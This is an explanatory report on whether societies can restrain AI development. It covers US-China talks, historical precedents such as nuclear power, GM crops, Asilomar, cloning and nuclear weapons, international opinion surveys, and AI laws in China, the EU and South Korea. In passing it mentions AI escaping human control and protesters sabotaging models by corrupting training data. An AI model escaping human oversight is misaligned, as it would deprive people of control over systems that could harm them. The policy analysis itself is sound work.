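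Checking compliance could also increase risk-taking. A government cannot verify a limit on capability without learning something about its rival's capability, and in the race model, rivals who learn how close they are may take more risks. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a developer had kept to the limit, but even that would require more access than either government has offered.

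Competition over chips also continued throughout the talks. Washington announced its November restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. McGuire thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. American opinion could be another obstacle, since 74 per cent of respondents to America's New Majority Project did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI development.

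Trump's remarks suggest that cost, as well as competition, is an obstacle to restraint. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit he said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". An agreement that bound both countries equally would address his worry that China might pull ahead, but not the one about the cost to American companies.

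Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic immediate aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks of advanced AI. Shared beliefs about the danger could make it easier to agree on limits later, because a government that thinks its rival takes the danger seriously has less reason to assume that the rival will exploit every pause. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

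## Have societies restrained other technologies they feared?

Some attempts to hold back earlier technologies succeeded, contrary to Vernor Vinge's claim that somebody will always build a useful technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people passed up a valuable technology because of the harm it might do to others. The collection can show that restraint is possible but not how often it works, because it leaves out feared technologies that went ahead anyway.

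Fear of a technology may lead engineers to make it safer, or companies to move it somewhere with fewer limits, without stopping its development. European opposition to genetically modified crops, for example, kept them out of most European fields while farmers in the Americas planted more of them every year.

### Nuclear power

People feared reactor accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Three accidents strengthened those fears: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

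Before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, more Americans supported nuclear power than opposed it. In a 1976 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 48 per cent wanted more plants and 31 per cent did not. The share who told Gallup that plants should cut back operations until stricter rules were in place rose from 40 per cent in 1976 to 66 per cent after Three Mile Island. It fell to 55 per cent by 1980 and was 66 per cent again just after Chernobyl.

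Analysts disagree about which event did the lasting damage to public support for nuclear power. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* argues that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public hostile, and cites a 1999 poll in which 60 per cent opposed building more plants and 26 per cent supported it. But an analysis of 26 years of polls by a researcher named Rosa, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, found that opposition had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, as nuclear weapons built up in Europe, and that Chernobyl changed little.

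American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the public turned against them. In 1974 the United States had 54 working reactors and another 197 on order, according to *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis, 2011). Orders then collapsed, and utilities completed fewer than half of the 197. All 104 reactors operating in 2011 had been ordered before 1974.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of this. Demand had been growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth fell to around 3 per cent after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities normally kept 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they needed at peak demand, and by 1975 they had 35 per cent more. Koomey and Hultman (2011), who give these figures in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, also point to interest rates that peaked at around 20 per cent, a severe problem for anyone borrowing to build a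 reactor. About 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident.

Rising costs are harder to separate from fear. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), which attributes this mainly to safety rules that became stricter and kept changing during construction. Opponents also took projects to court, and the delays added to the cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This suggests that some of the extra cost came from opposition. But costs per kilowatt also more than doubled in France between the 1970s and the 1990s, as Davis notes, even though protesters there had far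 less success.

The most likely explanation for the decline of American nuclear power is that weak demand and expensive borrowing started it, and public fear then made recovery harder by adding to costs. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) gives fear a larger role. Using data from 34 countries, it finds that growth in the number of working reactors fell sharply after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. But American reactors ordered in the 1970s took 14 years to build on average, so a collapse in orders after 1974 would have stopped growth in working reactors in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl.

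Their evidence on lobbying is more persuasive. Members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power more often. Public fear seems to have given nuclear power's competitors a new opportunity to oppose it.

Fear had a clearer effect in Italy and Germany. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants. In Germany, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of existing reactors in 2010, then decided within months of the Fukushima accident to close them all. The reactors were already built and their running costs had not suddenly changed, so economics cannot explain the reversal. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

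Other countries kept building. France had committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis without public or parliamentary debate, and still gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. By 2019 only five of the 51 reactors under construction worldwide were in the United States or in western and central Europe. The accidents also led to safer reactors. After Chernobyl, engineers corrected design faults in other reactors of the same type, and countries installed faster shutdown systems, according to GZERO Media (2026). But because democracies built few new reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and Makarin and colleagues find that such plants have more accidents.

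Restraint also led to deaths, because coal and gas plants replaced some of the lost nuclear power. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs. The estimated benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year. If major accidents are more likely than was assumed, the benefit would be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to outweigh the deaths and added costs.

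Americans have since become more supportive of nuclear power. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, 61 per cent favoured it in 2025. A year later, 53 per cent still opposed having a plant in their own area, down from 63 per cent in 2001 (Gallup, 2026). But a period of fear can slow a technology long after people stop being afraid. Reactor construction has not recovered as much as public support, partly because engineers and suppliers left the industry during the decades when nobody was ordering reactors.

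### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europeans feared that genetically modified (GM) crops would harm their health and spread altered genes to wild plants, and many disliked the power that the crops gave to a few seed companies. The first large American shipments of GM soya arrived in 1996, months after the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. Public trust in official assurances about food was low by then, which made these concerns worse.

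Shops turned against genetically modified (GM) food before most governments did. British supermarkets had been selling a labelled GM tomato purée without much trouble, but by 1999 they were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food under pressure from campaigners and customers. That June, several European governments announced that they would block new approvals, and the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops until 2004. A 2015 law let each member state ban GM cultivation on its own land, and 17 did so for their whole territory.

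European farmers have since grown only one GM crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But Europe still imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, largely GM, to feed animals. Research also moved abroad. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. This is stronger evidence that opposition moves work elsewhere than anything yet available on data centres, because BASF gave its reason for moving.

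Europe's restraint on GM crops probably prevented little harm to health. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that GM crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. Well-fed Europeans lost little by avoiding them, but the restraint also harmed people elsewhere. Zambia refused GM maize offered as food aid during a shortage in 2002, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

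### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and they were the first to worry about it. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest kinds of work.

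About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Some experiments needed sealed laboratories, others needed bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and a few were too dangerous to do. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into conditions for its grants.

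Public demand for restraint came after scientists had paused work, met and written rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held hearings in the summer of 1976 and suspended some of the research for several months. Developers' attitudes can therefore limit a technology before most voters have heard of it.

The result was mainly safer research. As evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than feared, the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules, and insulin made by modified bacteria reached patients in 1982. Some work did move abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. More seriously, the Soviet Union was secretly using the new genetics to develop biological weapons. The conference had left weapons off its agenda, and rules agreed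 in the open could not have stopped a secret programme.

Scientists have particular influence early on because a field is still small and its members depend on one another's approval. That also makes their restraint fragile. For decades, climate scientists treated geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the planet, as close to taboo. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

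Like Berg's group, the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI warned about their own work. But Berg's group also stopped the experiments that worried them, while the signatories asked for the means to slow down later. Most of the biologists in 1974 worked at universities and had nothing to sell, whereas the signatories work for companies that compete for customers and investors.

### Human reproductive cloning

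In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell. People quickly imagined parents ordering copies of themselves or of dead children. Human cloning also raised a medical objection. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in humans would have meant many miscarriages and probably sick babies.

Governments acted faster on human cloning than on any of the other technologies. Within weeks of the 1997 announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban, because legislators who all opposed cloning babies could not agree on whether to also ban cloning embryos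 for research.

Nobody has shown that a cloned child has been born, but other kinds of cloning continued. Companies clone pets, horses and cattle, American scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Societies can evidently forbid one use of a technology while allowing related ones. An attempt in the US Congress to do this failed, though, and researchers lost some public funding for medical work in the process.

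People had little reason to break the laws against cloning babies, because the procedure would have been unreliable and few would have paid for it. The laws might have failed if the temptation had been stronger. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited, although researchers in his field broadly agreed that it was too early to try this. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

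### Nuclear weapons

Countries kept building nuclear weapons despite widespread fear of them. Before anyone had made a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to get his colleagues to keep discoveries about fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. Szilard also feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and in 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt. That fear helped start the American programme, much as fear of Google's AI later helped create OpenAI.

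After Hiroshima, governments considered the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and tested its own bomb in 1949. By the mid-1980s, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

Later limits on nuclear weapons were narrower. Public alarm about radioactive fallout contributed to a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, but the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground. The treaty made testing less harmful to bystanders without slowing the arms race much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to one study in Hatz's review, this treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained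 from stopping the spread. President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks a shocking demonstration is not enough to explain why governments agree on controls. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was created more than a decade after the Second World War. President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to promote nuclear technology and strengthen American leadership. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

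### Which precedent does AI resemble?

The table gives a rough comparison. The entry for frontier AI describes the present and could soon be out of date.

| Technology | Who could pursue it | Visibility | Cost | Military value | Commercial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Utilities, governments | High | Very high | Indirect | Moderate |
| GM crops | A few seed companies, many farmers | High | Moderate | None | High |
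| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Many laboratories | Low | Low | Some | Low, then high |
| Human cloning | Skilled laboratories, clinics | Low until a birth | Low | None | Low |
| Nuclear weapons | A few governments | Moderate | Very high | Very high | None |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly in two countries | High for buildings, low for their use | Very high | High | Very high |

AI most resembles nuclear power in its cost and its need for large buildings, which is why local opposition can delay it. But nobody can disguise a reactor for long, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. Inspectors could track the chips instead, and a study in Hatz's review argues that this might make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as past nuclear agreements. Controlling chips is less useful once a model exists, because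 its owner or a thief can copy it at almost no cost. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts this with nuclear technology, which depends on scarce raw materials.

The number of developers is also in dispute. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) counts tens of firms across many countries and for that reason considers AI much harder to control than nuclear weapons. But far fewer companies can train the most capable models. A rule aimed only at those companies would be easier to enforce, until cheaper methods let others catch up.

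The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that societies held back is the reward for developing it. The owner of a nuclear plant earns money from electricity but nothing from the cleaner air, while AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would have profited from the restrained technologies the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong temptations being resisted. None of the other technologies in the table offered such large commercial and military rewards at the same time, so holding them back is limited evidence that restraint would work for AI.

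GM crops are the closest precedent for what happens if only some countries object to AI. A country could refuse to train powerful models but use foreign ones, as Europe feeds its animals on imported GM soya. Its citizens would still face most of the risks if a model trained abroad escaped human control.

Slowing the use of AI might also hold back its development less than slowing the use of nuclear power did. Engineers learn to build reactors more cheaply by building them, so each cancelled plant held back the technology. An AI developer can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

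Some critics think comparing AI with nuclear weapons is harmful. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that such comparisons encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. Hatz replies to sceptics that an analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The Baruch Plan, for instance, is a reason to expect rivals to reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

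AI Impacts also argues that restraint as effective as it was for nuclear power could do less to reduce the risk from AI. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves its risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, halving the number of developers would help much less, because one developer could still defy the restraint, as He Jiankui did when he created gene-edited babies.

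## Would a society that welcomes rapid AI also fail to restrain dangerous AI?

A developer trying to build a dangerous system is more likely to succeed where few people want limits on AI. According to the restraint claim, few people will want limits wherever most people want AI quickly. If that is right, developers are most likely to build dangerous AI in the countries least likely to stop them.

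### The argument and its weak step

The argument has three premises:

1. Rapid progress needs investors, politicians and a public who welcome it.
2. People who welcome rapid progress want fewer limits on AI.
3. Governments and companies restrain AI only as much as people want them to.

It follows that the societies that reach dangerous AI first will be the least ready to stop it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who want rapid AI progress won't want limits on it, because approving of fast progress is different from tolerating danger. In Chalmers's terms, a person can have a strong motive to stop one kind of AI without having any motive to stop AI in general.

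A defender could reply that the two attitudes are hard to separate in practice. A model with enough knowledge of biology to design drugs may also be able to design pathogens, so a rule against designing pathogens could delay the drugs. This reply is good when the proposed limit is broad, such as a ban on training any more capable model, but much weaker when the limit is a few weeks of testing before a company releases a finished model. People who want AI quickly may object to limits roughly in proportion to the delay they cause.

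### How much depends on the link

The risk of serious harm is the chance that a society reaches a dangerous AI capability over the next twenty years, multiplied by the chance that it then fails to stop that capability before it causes such harm. The figures below are invented to illustrate this calculation.

| Society (illustrative) | Chance of reaching the capability | Chance of stopping it, if reached | Risk |
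|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Wary | 30% | 60% | 12% |
| Receptive but strict | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Wary but lax | 30% | 20% | 24% |

The receptive society's risk is 40 per cent, more than three times the wary one's. If it became as strict as the wary society without slowing AI development, its risk would fall to 20 per cent, lower than that of a wary society with a deadlocked legislature, which rarely stops anything.

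The restraint claim means that the last two rows hardly ever occur. If every receptive society is lax and every wary one is strict, their risks differ by 28 percentage points. If strictness is instead unrelated to receptiveness, and half the societies of each kind are strict, the average risk is 30 per cent for receptive societies and 18 per cent for wary ones, a difference of 12 points. Those 12 points come entirely from the faster pace, so a receptive society would be more dangerous even if the restraint claim were false. The other 16 points in the first case come from the link between the two attitudes.

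A receptive society could make up for its speed only by being stricter than the wary one. To bring its risk down to 12 per cent, it would have to stop the capability 76 per cent of the time.

Wary societies are also affected by how strict receptive ones are, because a dangerous system may do harm far from where a company built it. If the failures of one receptive and one wary society from the table are independent, the chance that at least one of them fails is about 47 per cent. If the wary society gave up AI, its people would still face the 40 per cent chance that the receptive society fails. If it persuaded its receptive neighbour to become equally strict, the chance of at least one failure would fall to about 30 per cent.

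The calculation assumes that the pace of progress does not affect the chance of stopping a dangerous capability. This probably overstates that chance for fast-moving societies, because rapid progress leaves inspectors and legislators less time to notice a danger. Such a society could fail to stop dangerous AI even if its people were as cautious as anyone else's, and stronger public demand for limits might not help much.

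### Do people who like AI want fewer limits?

Nobody has measured these probabilities, but international surveys give some idea of how closely approval and caution go together. Both approval of AI and nervousness about it have grown worldwide, according to Ipsos polling included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The share of respondents who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 per cent in 2022 to 59 per cent in 2025, while the share who said such products made them nervous rose from 39 to 52 per cent. The countries in the survey changed somewhat over those years, but the rise in both figures suggests that liking AI and worrying about it are not opposites.

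Countries also differ much more in how they weigh AI's benefits against its risks than in whether they worry about it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, found that the share of people who thought the benefits outweighed the risks ranged from 30 per cent in Australia to 74 per cent in Nigeria. Moderate or high concern about the risks was almost equally common in emerging economies (78 per cent) and advanced ones (79 per cent), and was lowest in China, at 67 per cent.

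In China, one of the countries most enthusiastic about AI, a majority of survey respondents both welcome AI and want it regulated. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports in its summary for China that 92 per cent of respondents accepted or approved of AI and 63 per cent believed it required regulation. Those shares add up to 155 per cent, so at least 55 per cent of respondents must have given both answers.

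Enthusiasm for AI still seems to weaken the demand for limits somewhat. India was the only country in the study where fewer than half of respondents, 48 per cent, thought AI needed regulation, and 55 per cent of Indians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In Finland, 86 per cent wanted regulation and only 32 per cent thought the benefits were greater. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also suggests this, since the preference for safety they found in Western countries did not clearly appear in China. Their respondents had to give something up, so the experiment is better evidence for the restraint claim than a survey question about whether regulation is necessary.

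The Indian result may depend on the question asked. In another survey, by Ipsos and Google, that Stanford HAI also reports, 54 per cent of Indians preferred protecting industries through regulation, and 46 per cent preferred advancing science and medicine through AI. Indians were the most likely of the 21 nationalities surveyed to choose regulation. Someone who sees little need for AI rules in general may still want to protect an industry that employs their family.

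The table compares seven countries. The figures on concern come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that did not include China. The figures on trust come from Ipsos.

| Country, latest survey | Mainly concerned about AI (Poushter and colleagues) | Benefits outweigh risks (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Stanford HAI) |
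|---|---|---|---|
| China | not surveyed | 69% | not reported |
| India | 19% | 55% | 65% |
| South Korea | 16% | 49% | 46% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 32% |
| Germany | 29% | 37% | 49% |
| France | 35% | 33% | 42% |
| United States | 50% | 35% | 31% |

South Koreans were the least likely of any nationality in the Pew survey to be mainly concerned about AI, but only 22 per cent were mainly excited. Another 61 per cent were equally concerned and excited, the highest share of any country surveyed. A poll without that middle option could make the country look either eager or anxious.

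The United States is evidence that rapid AI progress does not need a welcoming public. Its companies lead AI development, yet Americans and Italians were the most likely of the 25 nationalities surveyed to be mainly concerned about AI. By June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were mainly concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and only 9 per cent were mainly excited, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The country's investors, politicians and developers have been much keener than its voters, and their support seems to have been enough for rapid progress.

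A defender of the restraint claim could therefore say that only the attitudes of people with power matter. The United States fits this version well, because leaders keen on AI have presided over fast progress and few binding limits. But this version is about a few hundred people rather than a society, and a single frightening incident can change what they do, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

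None of these surveys tests the claim directly, because none asked whether people would tolerate a dangerous capability in exchange for faster progress. The Melbourne study asked about 13 possible harms, including cyberattacks, job loss and misinformation, but not about AI-designed weapons or loss of human control. It also recruited people online, and Stanford HAI warns that online samples can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and found that only 14 per cent had heard a lot about AI and that about a quarter did not say whether it excited or concerned them. The enthusiasm in India's online figures may come mostly from people who already use AI.

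### Do the laws cover dangerous capabilities?

China has binding AI rules and a public that is enthusiastic about AI, so it appears to be a clear counterexample to the claim that a society that welcomes rapid AI will fail to restrain dangerous AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) contrasts China's binding rules and the European Union's strict AI laws with the American preference for voluntary measures. But a country can regulate AI heavily without restricting the most dangerous AI abilities, so whether China is a counterexample depends on what its rules restrain.

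China's AI rules mostly restrict content. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid discrimination, violations of privacy, and content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model and using it internally. A government-backed safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

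The Chinese government may not need a specific law to stop a developer. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale, worth about $37 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. No public campaign had called for this, which counts against the premise that governments restrain companies only as much as people want. It is unknown whether officials would act as quickly against a dangerous AI model. They might hesitate if they thought an American company was about to build the same thing.

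The European Union's AI Act deals with dangerous capabilities more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists four dangers: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The developer's duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. It can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

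The EU's recent postponement affects a different part of the act. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that duties for "high-risk" systems would now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Most of those duties had been due in August 2026. They cover uses such as sorting job applications, assessing credit and policing, where the likely harm is an unfair decision about somebody's life. Postponing them is a loss for the people affected, but it does not show that Europe has relaxed its rules on dangerous models.

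The history of the EU's AI Act gives some support to the claim that a society that welcomes rapid AI will also fail to restrain dangerous AI. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for general-purpose models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI start-up, and their governments had become less willing to limit AI as they grew more enthusiastic about it, which fits the claim. The final act still imposed binding duties, because the three governments had to compromise with the European Parliament and the other member states.

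The act also has limited reach because few of the companies that train the most capable models are European. The EU mainly controls what these companies may sell in its market, not what they train and use in their own countries.

South Korea comes closest to the receptive but strict society in the risk table, though its law is not very strict. The government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and in the Ipsos and Google survey 70 per cent of South Koreans put advancing science and medicine through AI ahead of protecting industries. Yet parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, well before the US Congress had passed anything similar. The law, which took effect in January 2026, supports the industry and sets rules on safety and labelling. Developers of systems that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train must identify and reduce risks and monitor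 safety incidents. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large developer would hardly notice, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China and South Korea, the two countries that welcome AI, seem quite willing to pass binding rules on it, but China has almost none on dangerous capabilities and South Korea's are weak. The United States does little better, although its public is wary. Most American voters prefer mandatory safety standards, but the laws in California and New York mainly require disclosure. Four cases cannot establish how closely public attitudes and restraint are related, particularly when a large, rich and worried country has so few limits.

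### Do people welcome AI because they trust the rules?

People may welcome AI because they expect their government to control it. In that case, strict rules could make a society receptive to AI, whereas the restraint claim is that enthusiasm causes weak rules.

Chinese confidence in the government is the evidence usually cited on this question. Axios reported that in a 2023 KPMG study, 86 per cent of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 70 per cent in India, 49 per cent in the United States and 45 per cent in the United Kingdom. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally have more trust in their own country to regulate it.

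The 2025 study found a strong correlation (0.64) between thinking that current safeguards are adequate and accepting AI. Adequate rules may reassure people, who then accept AI. Or people who already like AI may assume that the rules are good enough and see no need for more, as the restraint claim predicts. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations with a single survey. They would need to interview the same people before and after a government changed its rules.

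The timing of the Chinese figures is a reason to doubt that AI rules produced the confidence. The University of Melbourne and KPMG ran the earlier survey in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT and months before China adopted its main rules on generative AI. Some narrower rules on algorithms already existed, but most of the confidence probably reflected trust in the state generally, or reluctance to criticise it to a stranger.

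Even in the later survey, many Chinese respondents seem to have trusted rules they did not know about. Only 49 per cent were aware of any AI regulations or policies in their country, but 69 per cent thought the safeguards were sufficient, so at least 20 per cent held that view without being aware of any rules.

Americans' trust in their country to regulate AI also seems to depend on who is in office. Republicans and Democrats live under the same AI laws, but in March 2025, two months after President Trump's return, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

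Countries' worry about AI is only weakly linked to how much they trust their government to regulate it. If that trust made whole countries welcome AI, the least worried countries should also be the most trusting. Across the 21 countries in both the Pew and Ipsos surveys, the correlation between being mainly concerned about AI and trusting the government to regulate it is about −0.2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. With so few countries, that could easily be chance. Japan is one of the exceptions, with little concern and very little trust. South Koreans are less worried than Indians but also much less trusting.

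Trust could still lead to weak restraint even if nobody tolerates danger. People who believe that officials are handling the problem have little reason to campaign for stricter rules or to check whether the existing ones work. This does no harm if the officials are competent, but if they are not, even a society that cares a great deal about safety could discover too late that nobody was ensuring it.

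### Could expecting a singularity prevent one?

The restraint claim also assumes that a receptive society stays receptive as dangerous AI approaches. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would remain passive. Forecasts of "gradual disempowerment" describe people slowly losing influence as AI takes over jobs, culture and government. He objects that these forecasts leave out strikes, protest movements and political conflict, although earlier technological upheavals provoked all of these.

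He distinguishes the technological singularity from what he calls a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by expecting the technological one. People start to act as though self-improving machines were already on their way, and their reaction becomes strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. This can happen before anybody has built such a machine, and even if nobody ever could.

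The prediction that AI will soon escape human control in a technological singularity may defeat itself, because it could lead people to stop the work that would have made it true. Jedlička describes two possible outcomes. In one, the social reaction halts AI's advance and the singularity never comes. In the other, people ignore the warnings or act too late, and it comes anyway.

The first outcome requires organisations, a shared account of what is wrong, and politicians whom opponents can influence, as well as fear. Jedlička's examples of early resistance include hunger strikes by people who fear AI, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers had a union and a contract to negotiate, and they won limits on how studios use AI. The hunger strikers had neither, and the companies continued their work. But the writers were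 defending their jobs, and their agreement did not slow the training of new models.

The idea is hard to test. Jedlička defines a social singularity by its effect on AI's course, so nobody could be sure one had begun until it had already changed that course. His paper is a conceptual argument, with no data on how often predictions of a new technology provoke successful resistance. The data-centre protests and the companies' pauses of 2026 are not clear examples, because electricity bills and past incidents explain them better than fear of a singularity. The employees' letter of July 2026 was closer to what he describes, but it did not ask for a slowdown.

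Jedlička's claim that the timing of such a reaction would be difficult to predict is better supported. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on how protests spread gives one reason. In his example, 100 people will each join a protest once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody starts, and everyone eventually joins. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the protest stops at a single person, though the two crowds hold almost identical opinions. A poll could not have distinguished the two crowds, so a country that looks receptive may be one small event away from mass opposition, or may never reach it.

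Enthusiasm could also lock in AI development before opposition forms. Economists use "lock-in" for a choice that becomes too costly to reverse, whether or not it was the best one. Jedlička mentions how the British parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846. The wider track had performed better in trials, but companies had already laid about seven times as much of the narrower kind, and parliament made that the standard for most new lines.

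Something similar could happen with AI as more people come to depend on it. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on continued growth and who have the money to defend it. People who have lost work or independence to AI might form an opposing bloc. If enthusiasm leads to rapid adoption, the loyalists could become powerful before the people harmed by AI have organised. Existing investment can already count against restraint. President Trump, for example, has said he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

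A made-up example shows why the speed of adoption matters. Suppose that stopping the development of more powerful AI would cost a country 1 per cent of its national income today, and that voters would never accept a cost above 8 per cent. In an enthusiastic country, the cost doubles every year as businesses come to rely on continued progress, so it reaches the limit in three years. In a more cautious country, it doubles every two years and reaches the limit in six. If convincing evidence of danger appears after four years, the cautious country can still stop, at a cost of 4 per cent. Stopping would cost the enthusiastic country 16 per cent, which its voters would reject even if they were as afraid as voters in the cautious country.

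The lock-in argument is more persuasive for the use of AI than for its further development. A hospital that relies on an existing model to read scans could keep using it if the government banned training a more powerful one. The ban would mainly hurt the companies and investors who had paid for future progress. They may have great influence, but they are far fewer than the people who use AI. A government that wanted to stop development could reduce resistance by promising that existing services would continue.

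Enthusiasm for AI can also fade before it has any lasting effect. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that between 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71 to 44 per cent in Brazil and from 72 to 55 per cent in India. These declines don't prove a general turn against AI, because countries that start with very high approval have further to fall, and Ipsos found opinion of AI's benefits improving worldwide over the same years. The Melbourne researchers also found that expectations of AI's benefits had hardly changed in most of the 17 countries they could compare, while concern about its risks had risen in nine. Many people seem to have become more worried about AI without expecting fewer benefits from it.
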